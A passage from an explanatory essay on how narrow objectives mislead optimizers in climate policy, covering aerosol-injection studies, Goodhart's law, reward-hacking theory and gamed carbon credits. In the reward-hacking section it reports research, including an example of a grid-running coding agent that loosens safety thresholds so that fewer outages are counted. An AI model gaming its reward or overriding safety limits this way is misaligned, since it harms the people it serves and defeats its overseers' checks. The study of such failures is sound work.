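# AI optimizers in climate policy, carbon markets and solar geoengineering: the risk of narrow objectives

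## Optimizers, objectives and where climate decisions use them

An optimizer is a person, institution or program that searches for the action that scores best on a stated objective. Climate policy depends on many of them. Companies look for projects that earn carbon credits cheaply, economists compute the emissions path that scores highest in a model of the world economy, and climate scientists use algorithms to work out where to put reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. In each case, someone has to turn a goal that is hard to measure, roughly "a climate people can live with", into a number. The risk of a narrow objective is that the number leaves things out, and an optimizer can sometimes improve its score by sacrificing them. This risk is older than AI, but AI systems now do some of the measuring and, in research, some of the searching.

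Suppose a planner's only objective is to return the global mean temperature to its earlier level by injecting reflective particles over the equator. In *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used climate-model simulations to estimate that each degree of greenhouse warming adds about 0.065 millimetres of rain and snow a day, averaged over the globe, while each degree of cooling from equatorial injection removes 0.087. Cancelling the warming exactly would therefore meet the objective but leave the world slightly drier, by about 8 millimetres a year for every degree cancelled. That is a small change in the global average, but farming depends on local rainfall, and the planner's objective does not account for people who want their rainfall preserved as well as their temperature.

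In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) compared a narrow objective with a broader one. They warmed the ocean by 4 °C in an atmospheric model, then let an optimizer choose how strongly to cool five bands of ocean to return land temperatures to normal. The narrow objective counted only the average land temperature, while the broader one also penalized departures from the original temperature pattern, place by place. The narrow solution removed 93.2% of the warming on land and the broader one removed 92.3%. But the narrow solution put a third of its cooling on the equator, under the tropical rain belt, and turned the warmed world's surplus of tropical rain into a deficit of about the same size. The broader solution's error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller, even though neither objective included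 rainfall.

This is an idealized simulation in which the model cools the sea surface directly, without using particles or clouds. Dubey and colleagues do not present it as a plan for deployment. It is useful because the objective changed while the optimizer, the model and the five levers stayed the same.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

The change itself was tiny. Leaving out some small penalties on large or jumpy interventions, the optimizer minimizes

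*L* = *α* × (average error)² + *β* × (spatial variance of the error)

where the error is the gap between the temperature at each place on land and its target. Set *β* to 0 and only the average counts. Set it to 0.5 and the pattern counts too. *L* is the objective, the quantity that the optimizer tries to make as small as possible (or, in other problems, as large as possible). In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, the objective goes by the name of reward.

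A constraint is a condition that an action must meet however well it would otherwise score. Brody and colleagues let their solver choose any mix of particle injections across seven latitudes, under two constraints. No injection rate could be negative, because sprayed particles can't be taken back out, and the cooling had to offset the warming exactly. An optimizer will trade one term of its objective against another, but it can't trade away a constraint. Rainfall can therefore be protected either as a term in the objective or as a constraint. If it is in neither, drying out a region won't worsen a plan's score or rule the plan out.

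There is also luck. In the Dubey experiment the temperature pattern worked as a proxy for rainfall, a proxy being a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. The land average was a poor proxy. Nothing in the formula reveals which is which. Dubey and colleagues found out by checking quantities that they had left out of the objective, and they recommend this check to anyone designing such an intervention. They also note an earlier aerosol study in which a temperature target built from the global mean and two large-scale gradients did not restore rainfall by itself. (The general worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target.)

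Adding more terms to the objective helps, but someone must then choose their weights, which cannot be derived from physics. When Brody and colleagues scored strategies on both temperature and precipitation at every point on the map, no strategy did best on both, and the best overall strategy depended on the weight given to each. SRM360 makes a similar point about earlier decisions in *How Could SRM Go Wrong?*, a guide to the ways solar geoengineering might misfire. It says there is no right answer to how far to cool the planet or whether to favour the poles or the tropics, and countries could disagree sharply over these choices.

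### Three kinds of optimizer

The word "optimizer" covers very different things. One is a market or agency that pays by a metric. A forest project earns more when its credited tonnes go up, and a fuel supplier under a biofuel mandate complies by selling litres. Nobody in such a system has to compute an optimum, because many people try things and others copy whatever pays. The participants may know what the metric misses but aren't paid to act on it.

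A mathematical solver is much easier to inspect. Its objective and constraints are written out, so anyone who can read the formula can check whether it includes rainfall. Brody and colleagues gave their formula to a standard routine for quadratic problems, which have a single minimum that the routine can be relied on to find. Any disagreement is then about the formula or the climate model behind it. However, a solver uses nothing beyond the formula, so it can return an absurd plan that a forester might have refused.

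Other optimizers are trained AI systems. In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to set the aerosol concentration each month based on the state of a simulated climate. The network begins with random choices, and training reinforces whatever raises the reward. The designers write the reward, but the strategy emerges from training and is stored in the network's parameters, where, Quan and colleagues warn, people may find it hard to understand. They also foresaw that the network could raise its reward in an undesirable way, by damping the climate's ordinary year-to-year swings, because any departure from the target lowers the reward. They scored five-year averages instead, and the problem did not appear.

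These kinds of optimizer can be combined. Dubey and colleagues ran their solver through AI models of the atmosphere, and a company seeking credits can use any software. But the distinction still matters when judging how strong the evidence is. The recorded failures in carbon markets and biofuel policy are failures of people and institutions. The aerosol results, both good and bad, come from simulations. Nobody has built an AI planner with real authority over the climate, so what one would do is a matter of argument.

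### Carbon credits, economic models and aerosols

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project's developer claims to have avoided or removed. The buyer typically uses it to offset its own emissions. Private standard-setters, such as Verra in the United States, make many of the rules. Under the rules in Verra's *VCS Program Details*, a developer registers a project and follows an approved methodology, accredited outside bodies validate the project and verify its monitored results, and Verra's registry records the credits. The developer earns credits on the difference between actual emissions and a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can check that estimate by observation, because the project went ahead. A generous baseline yields more credits for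 the same forest, and several scandals over excess credits began this way.

An integrated assessment model, or IAM, joins the economy, emissions and climate in one set of equations, and researchers and governments use it to compare climate policies. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, divides IAMs into simple ones (DICE, PAGE, FUND), which economists often use to estimate the cost to society of one more ton of carbon dioxide, and complex ones (GCAM, IMAGE, WITCH and others), which link separate modules for energy, land and climate. Cavraro writes the general problem like this:

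choose actions *u*(1), …, *u*(*T*) to minimize Σ *J*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)), subject to *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)) and *g*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)) ≤ 0

Here *x* is the state of the world (carbon in the air, temperature, capital), *u* is what policy can set (such as a carbon tax), and *J* is the objective. The function *g* expresses the limits, such as a cap on warming, and *f* describes how the world responds. This formulation only loosely fits some of the big models, which balance supply and demand period by period and don't maximize anything over the century. Modellers disagree about *f*, so their results differ. In Cavraro's comparison, for a future in which social and economic trends continue much as before, WITCH gives 235 exajoules of energy from coal and IMAGE gives 510.

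Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the most studied form of solar geoengineering, is a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. High-altitude aircraft would spray a gas that forms the particles, imitating a large volcanic eruption. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet's surface by 0.2 to 0.6 °C over the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026). SAI doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly. An optimizer could choose how much to inject, at which latitudes and in which seasons.

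A mistake in the objective would be hard to catch beforehand with a small trial. The National Academies pointed out in *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) that an experiment big enough to produce a detectable change in regional rainfall would have to run for decades at a scale that amounts to deployment. No experiment close to that scale exists. Harvard researchers abandoned a small balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. A start-up called Make Sunsets launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them, so it is an optimizer paid by a metric, but a very small one. Poulin reports that it had disclosed releasing about 0.1 tons.

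### What AI does in each area in 2026

Uses of optimizers can be grouped by how close they come to a decision. A deployed use produces output that a real programme acts on. An advisory use informs a person who is free to ignore it. A research-only use produces output for studies.

Carbon markets are the furthest along, mainly in measurement. According to CarbonFYI's *Carbon Market News* (2026), Verra named three companies in May 2026, Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial, to supply satellite-based data for its tree-planting and forest-restoration methodology. These data determine the benchmark against which a project's growth is counted, so they directly affect the number of credits. This use is already deployed, but whether it counts as AI depends on how each company turns images into forest estimates. This is commonly done with a trained model, but the announcement mentions only remote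 sensing. Verra and outside auditors still review every project's data.

Other digital tools speed up the paperwork. Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first carbon credits under DMRV pilot for high-frequency issuances* (2026) reports a live pilot of digital monitoring in which Verra can issue credits monthly or every two months. Verra (2026) says it has streamlined registration and verification by 60% through its technology programme. Neither the pilot nor the programme necessarily uses AI. Carbon Pulse's *Startup launches AI platform aimed at easing carbon credit certification process* describes a clearer case, software that looks for gaps in a developer's compliance before the auditors do. This software only advises, and it advises the developer, who gains from more credits. No registry appears to let an AI system decide by itself how many credits to issue.

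*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a collaboration with the European Environment Agency, is the clearest climate-policy example with a public body behind it, though it is only research. It has several learning programs search for climate policies together. Training needs a huge number of climate calculations, so the team replaced a simple climate model with an emulator, a fast neural network that imitates it. The emulator learned from 20,000 emissions trajectories, runs each step about a thousand times faster than the original, and matches its global temperature to within 0.0004 °C on average. For cases too slow to check in full, the team proposes running the resulting emissions through the original model. No government seems to have let a system like this make a climate-policy choice.

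All AI work on stratospheric aerosols is also research, and much of it involves building emulators, because a century-long run of a detailed model can take about 35 days. The *AIDE-SAI* (2026) project is building one to explore how uncertainties in plumes, particles and chemistry add up. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a training set of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first machine-learning dataset to include aerosol injection. Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) propose using deep learning, along with methods for explaining its output, to assess side effects faster. The European Space Agency has also funded work on detection, and its *STATISTICS Final Report* considers how satellites and machine learning might help to spot a deployment by someone else.

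So far, AI has steered stratospheric aerosols only in simulation. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder and Hornigold, 2019) proposed the idea, partly because simulations of naive injection had shown severe regional effects in places such as India and West Africa. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) listed a "planetary control system" as a possible project, but flagged it as long-term (after 2040) and uncertain in its impact. Quan and colleagues have taken the idea furthest, with a network they call a proof of concept. Their work uses an older climate model, seven latitude bands, and particles that do not drift with the wind. When Dubey and colleagues reviewed earlier methods in September 2026, the only reinforcement-learning work they cited was Schroeder and Hornigold's proposal and Quan's network.

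## Why pushing hard on a proxy can harm the goal

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries chose monetary measures that had moved in step with inflation and made them targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

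This warning is useful, but it leaves open why the collapse happens and how much pressure causes it. Both questions matter because climate policy has to rely on proxies.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The *regressional* form comes from noise. Suppose a fund ranks home-insulation schemes by their estimated savings and pays for the top few. A scheme can reach the top because it saves a lot of energy or because its savings were overestimated, and usually for both reasons. The chosen schemes will therefore save less, on average, than their estimates. Any inexact measure has this problem, even when the people using it are honest.

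The *extremal* form occurs when an optimizer pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. For example, a forestry agency's records might show that plots with more seedlings store more carbon. If the agency then planted ten times the usual number per hectare, the crowded trees could die in the first dry summer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the scale goes up.

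In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Suppose a ministry notices that towns with many car chargers have low transport emissions, and installs chargers everywhere. Those towns got chargers because their residents already drove electric cars, so adding chargers to a town of diesel drivers doesn't reduce its emissions.

The *adversarial* form requires other people with their own aims. If a regulator measures methane leaks at gas plants on the first Monday of each month, operators will learn to shut down their leakiest equipment on those Mondays. Thomas and Uminsky describe a real case from the 2000s, when English hospitals had targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of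 surveyed patients said they had been.

### The best of a hundred claims

The regressional form can be worked out by hand. A fund can pay for one of 100 climate projects. The projects' true savings, *G*, measured relative to the average project, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each project claims savings of *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where the error *ξ* is independent of *G* and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No project is cheating, and the claims are right on average.

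The fund takes the highest claim. Claims have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, and the largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning claim averages about 3.55. How much of that is real? True savings supply half of the variance in claims, so

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)) = *m*/2

and the winner's expected true savings are only about 1.77. The rest is luck. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for this set-up: if *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal, a share *ρ*² of the apparent gain is real.

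Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best turns out worse than estimated on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, yet the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above zero. With 30 options, the figure would be about 2.

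The optimizer's curse inflates the estimate, but the choice may still be good. The fund expected 3.55 and got 1.77, whereas a random pick would have earned 0 and perfect information only 2.51. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates pulled further. Here that means halving every estimate, which corrects the forecast without changing the ranking.

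The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose five of the 100 projects keep such poor accounts that their errors have a standard deviation of 20. The winning claim now averages about 24 and nearly always comes from one of those five, and the winner's expected true savings drop below 0.2. Almost all of the gain is lost, although the other 95 claims are as good as before. If the fund knew which five were unreliable, it could divide their claims by about 400 and choose sensibly among the others, but it usually would not know.

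### How much depends on the tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned this into theorems. They keep *M* = *G* + *ξ*, assume in most of their results that goal and error are independent, and study the top fraction *α* of proposals as *α* shrinks. Under a *weak* Goodhart's law, the correlation between measure and goal within that top group falls to zero, so further selection is useless. Under a *strong* one, the correlation turns negative, so further selection does damage. Which happens depends mainly on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls slowly under a power law, where the probability of an error bigger than *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x* raised to some fixed power.

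| True value *G* | Error *ξ* | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Expected true value rises, then stays flat |
| Normal | Normal | Expected true value keeps rising, while the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Expected true value rises, then falls back to the average of all proposals |
| Power law | Power law, clearly thinner tail | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide |
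| Power law | Power law, clearly thicker tail | The correlation eventually turns negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a proxy's errors are thick-tailed, selecting on it can start to harm the goal once the selected fraction drops to about √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, which most policy analysts would welcome, that is nearly half of all proposals. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is a rough guide. In one of their cases, where the goal was also thick-tailed, the formula put the start of harm at about one proposal in 256, but it actually began at about one in four million.

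When the error is independent of true value, the expected true value of the selected proposals can't drop below the average of all proposals, however heavy the error's tail, because a higher *G* always makes a proposal more likely to clear the bar. At worst, the fund has wasted its effort and does no better than if it had picked proposals at random.

Without independence the floor disappears, and real claims are often not independent of the truth. The developer whose project saves least has the most to gain from exaggerating. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption and found that for normal variables and a high bar *m*

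E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. The fund's original problem has *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, which gives the factor of one half again. Now set *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so that errors are larger and run high where savings run low. The claims have exactly the same spread as before and the best of 100 still averages 3.55, but its expected true savings are 0.89 *below* the average project. No heavy tail is involved. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does, and this example breaks that condition.

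They call the favourable outcome "benign" Goodhart, in which the correlation between the proxy and the goal fades to zero at the top but the goal still rises. At the other extreme, El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a deliberate worst case with dependent errors. In it, the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Someone who looks only at the claims can't tell which of these situations they are in.

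### When no amount of optimizing can hurt

A fund choosing from a list is a simple optimizer. A planner that acts month after month chooses a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and reinforcement learning searches over policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe however the search goes. They call a proxy *hackable* if any policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

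In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. It gives no credit for some improvements, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

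That safety can fail once the robot is allowed to act at random. The forgetful proxy scores cleaning the attic half the time at 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen at 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the order is reversed. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes all the random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

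The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Its main limitation is its definition of hackability, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. A single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't determine whether the optimizer's final policy is good, bad or disastrous. Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if fully optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than that reference policy. For a climate programme, the natural reference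 is whatever people were doing before.

### Rising, then falling

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy harms the true goal. They built small simulated worlds (grids, grids with a cliff, random networks and trees), drew pairs of reward functions at random, and blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. Then they optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't carry over to carbon markets or aerosols. The experiments show that the drop can happen without an adversary or an unusual set-up, but most flawed proxies in these worlds didn't cause it.

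One explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving through the interior improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a face, which is the limit of what is possible, and moves along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, so the risk grows the harder the proxy is optimized.

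The same picture yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers are confident that the true reward lies within 20° of the proxy. While the path runs within 70° of the proxy's direction, it must be within 90° of the true reward's, so the true reward can't be falling. Past 70° it might be. In general, for an angle *θ*, training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance the policy moved) < sin *θ* × (size of the proxy reward)

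In the experiments this rule prevented every drop, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it guards against every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The designers must also supply *θ*, and if the real gap is wider than they think, the rule may give no protection.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a bounded true reward and a broad class of ways to apply pressure, the true reward has at most one turning point. It uses "hacking threshold" for the point where more pressure starts to lower the true reward. A single turning point would make it much easier to know when to stop, but there may not always be only one. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations with another heavy-tailed error, the log-normal, the goal rose, fell and rose again,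 though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies at once, so that it can't succeed by exploiting the flaws of just one.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an optimizer far more capable than any that exists. It knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They prove that preventing such an optimizer from causing a catastrophe can require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The designer must in effect list many acceptable outcomes, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns,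 so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

The proof makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, or at most that outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. But anyone who knows that a blackout in Spain is bad can guess that one in Portugal is too, and the more human preferences follow patterns like this, the less information a designer needs to give. The companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy pursued with limited pressure does better than acting blindly, though the result doesn't specify how much pressure is too much.

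### Policies still need metrics

Every policy needs metrics, and a fund that distrusts its ranking still has to spend its money on something. The mathematics largely supports using an imperfect metric. With honest, normally distributed errors, choosing the top claim yielded 1.77 and ignoring the claims yielded 0, so discarding the metric would have been the worse mistake. The theorems are a reason to avoid unlimited pressure on a proxy whose errors have not been examined. An optimizer can stop early, stay close to a policy with a known record, or, like the proposed "quantilizers", pick at random among good options instead of taking the top one.

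Better measurement helps too. If the fund gets a second claim for each project, whose error is equally large but independent, and ranks projects by the average of the two, the winner's expected true savings rise from 1.77 to about 2.05. If both claims share the same error, the second adds nothing. Thomas and Uminsky, who don't want to abandon metrics either, recommend using several, adding accounts from people with direct experience, and involving the people the policy affects most. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. They also warn against combining the metrics into one score. That score would be a new proxy, and people would then optimize it.

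An independent measure also helps people notice a problem. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the telltale pattern is a proxy that goes up while a separate assessment goes down, though an exploit can also be present from the start or leave real performance unchanged. The survey of English patients was a check of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy also needs validation under the selection pressures it will face. A formula for carbon savings may work well on forests that people planted for other reasons, but that is weak evidence of how it will work on the forests they choose once the formula determines what they earn.

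## Carbon credits and the baseline nobody can observe

A carbon-crediting programme pays for the difference between two worlds, and only one of them exists. In its simplest form, the sum is

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Project emissions are what the site emits once the project is running, and the baseline is an estimate of what it would have emitted without the project. Leakage is any extra emissions the project causes elsewhere, such as when loggers who can't enter one forest cut down another.

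Suppose a developer protects a forest and predicts that, without the project, clearing would release 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. With the project, clearing inside the forest releases 60,000 tonnes, and displaced farmers release another 10,000 by clearing land next door, so the developer earns 30,000 credits. If the developer's consultant had argued for a baseline of 150,000 tonnes, perhaps by pointing to a planned road, the same project would have earned 80,000 credits. If the true figure without the project was 70,000 tonnes, the project did not reduce emissions at all (70,000 − 60,000 − 10,000 = 0), and every credit is excess. Buyers who emit a tonne for each credit could then raise emissions by up to 30,000 tonnes under the first baseline and 80,000 under the second.

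So a developer can raise the score either by cutting the project's emissions, which takes rangers or machinery, or by arguing for a higher baseline.

A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the credits. A wind farm that investors were going to build anyway is not additional, however much coal power it replaces. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016), Munnings, Leard and Bento separate additionality from crediting, which concerns how many tonnes the activity saved. A project can be additional and still receive five times as many credits as it should. The formula also leaves out permanence, meaning that the carbon stays out of the air. A forest that earned credits last year can burn this year, so programmes usually hold back some credits in a reserve as insurance.

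Munnings and colleagues also describe two ways in which bad baselines attract bad projects. Under moral hazard, a developer raises emissions while the regulator is setting the baseline. Under adverse selection, owners of sites that would have had low emissions anyway are the most eager to join, because a standard baseline overpays them. Both can happen without anyone lying, and both make the errors largest where the real savings are smallest. When errors follow that pattern, selecting the projects with the highest claimed savings can do worse than picking at random.

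### Making a waste gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for some plastics. It is a very powerful greenhouse gas, and a factory can destroy nearly all of it by burning it at high temperature. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries count emission cuts in developing countries towards their own targets. Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

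Credits for destroying HFC-23 sold for far more than the destruction cost. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, a tonne of HFC-23 that cost at most €11,700 to destroy could bring in about €280,000. By July 2015, 19 projects had received credits for 540 million tonnes, around a third of everything the CDM had issued.

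This gave factories a reason to stay wasteful. HFC-23 can exceed 4% of a plant's HCFC-22 output, but Munnings and colleagues note that US operators had brought it down to between 1.5% and 3% by tuning the process. If a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and the rules credit a waste rate of up to 3%, running at 3% gives it 300 tonnes of HFC-23 to destroy and earns it 3.51 million credits. If its engineers halved the waste rate, the factory would lose half of those credits, or about €42 million at the peak price.

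The factories behaved much as expected from this arithmetic. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to compare periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they could not. Plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Total HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. This comparison is persuasive because it uses observed production with and without the incentive, so it doesn't need an estimate of what a hypothetical plant would have done.

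The CDM's board eventually suspended the crediting method in 2010, after the campaign group CDM Watch formally asked for a revision and a UN panel confirmed major loopholes (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). The European Union, the main buyer, barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013.

The same thing happened in Russia under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for industrialized countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports an analysis by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of plants that made HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 output before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% afterwards. Output of useful products did not rise to match, and Schneider estimated the extra credits at 28 to 33 million. Host countries could choose whether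 to involve the scheme's international supervisors, and only 3% of its credits had come from projects they oversaw.

Munnings and colleagues judge the CDM more favourably. Baselines can also be too low, and some of the CDM's rules were deliberately conservative. If a factory's baseline stays fixed while its business would have grown anyway, the factory destroys some gas for which it receives no credit. Munnings and colleagues modelled 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013, allowed for the perverse incentives, and found that these uncredited reductions probably came close to cancelling the excess credits.

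This doesn't contradict Schneider, because factories can game a rule even if its errors in the other direction happen to offset the gaming. But that offset depends on scenarios for how much HCFC-22 the factories would have made without the CDM, so the defence of the programme also rests on a baseline that nobody observed. The offset would also have been luck, since nobody designed the conservative rules to match the gaming tonne for tonne.

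### Would a perfect baseline be enough?

Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's paper, uses a game to argue that a regulator might issue bad credits even if it knew the true baseline, so a better estimate might not solve the problem. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the game works.

A developer can invest in a plant that earns 500 and emits 100 tonnes, or in another business that earns 1,000 and emits 10. Without credits, the developer picks the other business. Equipment costing 400 would cut the plant's emissions to 20 tonnes, and the regulator could issue 80 credits, worth 20 each, for the 80-tonne cut. With credits, the plant earns 500 + 1,600 − 400 = 1,700, so the developer picks the plant.

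The regulator knows all this and announces that it won't pay, but the developer builds the plant anyway. The regulator must then choose between 100 tonnes of emissions without credits and 20 tonnes with them, and it chooses 20. The developer expected this, so the threat didn't deter it. Emissions end up at 20 tonnes instead of 10, even though the regulator had perfect information. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a developer who always builds gets the best possible result every time.

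Calel's conclusion depends on the regulator in his game counting only the plant's emissions. But whoever buys the 80 credits may use them to emit 80 tonnes, which brings the total back to 100. A regulator that counted the buyers' emissions too would gain nothing by issuing credits and would have no reason to give in. So the regulator in the game also has a narrow objective. Unlike the board in the game, the real board was able to suspend the method, though it did so only after outsiders had exposed the problem. Calel would prefer a regulator that can bind itself to refuse, or a public fund that pays directly for destroying the gas and creates no credits.

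### Cookstoves and small generous assumptions

Hundreds of millions of households cook over open fires. A developer that gives them more efficient stoves earns credits for the wood the households no longer burn. Nobody weighs the wood in every kitchen, so the developer calculates the number of credits by multiplying several estimates: how many stoves are in use, how often people use them, how much fuel each one saves, and how much carbon dioxide that fuel would have added to the air. The last estimate depends on what share of the wood people cut faster than it could grow back, because regrowing trees reabsorb the carbon from the rest.

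Gill-Wiehe, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, compared five crediting methods with the published research on each of these inputs. They estimated that the projects in their sample had received, on average, 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. The biggest source of error was the share of wood that does not grow back, and others were low stove use and "stacking", in which a family uses the new stove but also keeps using the old fire.

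A ninefold overestimate can arise without fraud, because errors in the inputs multiply. If five inputs are each 56% too high, the product is about nine times too high (1.56⁵ ≈ 9.2). A reviewer might accept each assumption on its own, and a developer who can choose among approved methods and default values has a reason to take the generous end of each range. Gill-Wiehe and colleagues rebuilt the calculation from the literature without measuring fuel use at every project, so their result for any single project could be well off.

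They also compared methods, and found that one from the standard-setter Gold Standard, which requires developers to meter fuel use directly, over-credited by only 1.5 times. Metering doesn't reveal the baseline either, but it replaces several of the estimates with a measurement, which leaves fewer estimates for an optimizer to exploit.

### Forests and their invisible twins

Baselines are harder to estimate for forest projects because deforestation depends on beef prices, roads, elections and drought. Under the older methods, a developer would typically choose a reference region, extrapolate its past deforestation, and claim credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual deforestation in the project forest.

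*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) checked such forecasts at 26 project sites in six countries. It used a method called synthetic control, which compares each site with a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose deforestation had closely followed the site's before the project began. Later deforestation in the mixture is used to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Unlike a forecast, this estimate reflects actual changes in prices and politics during those years.

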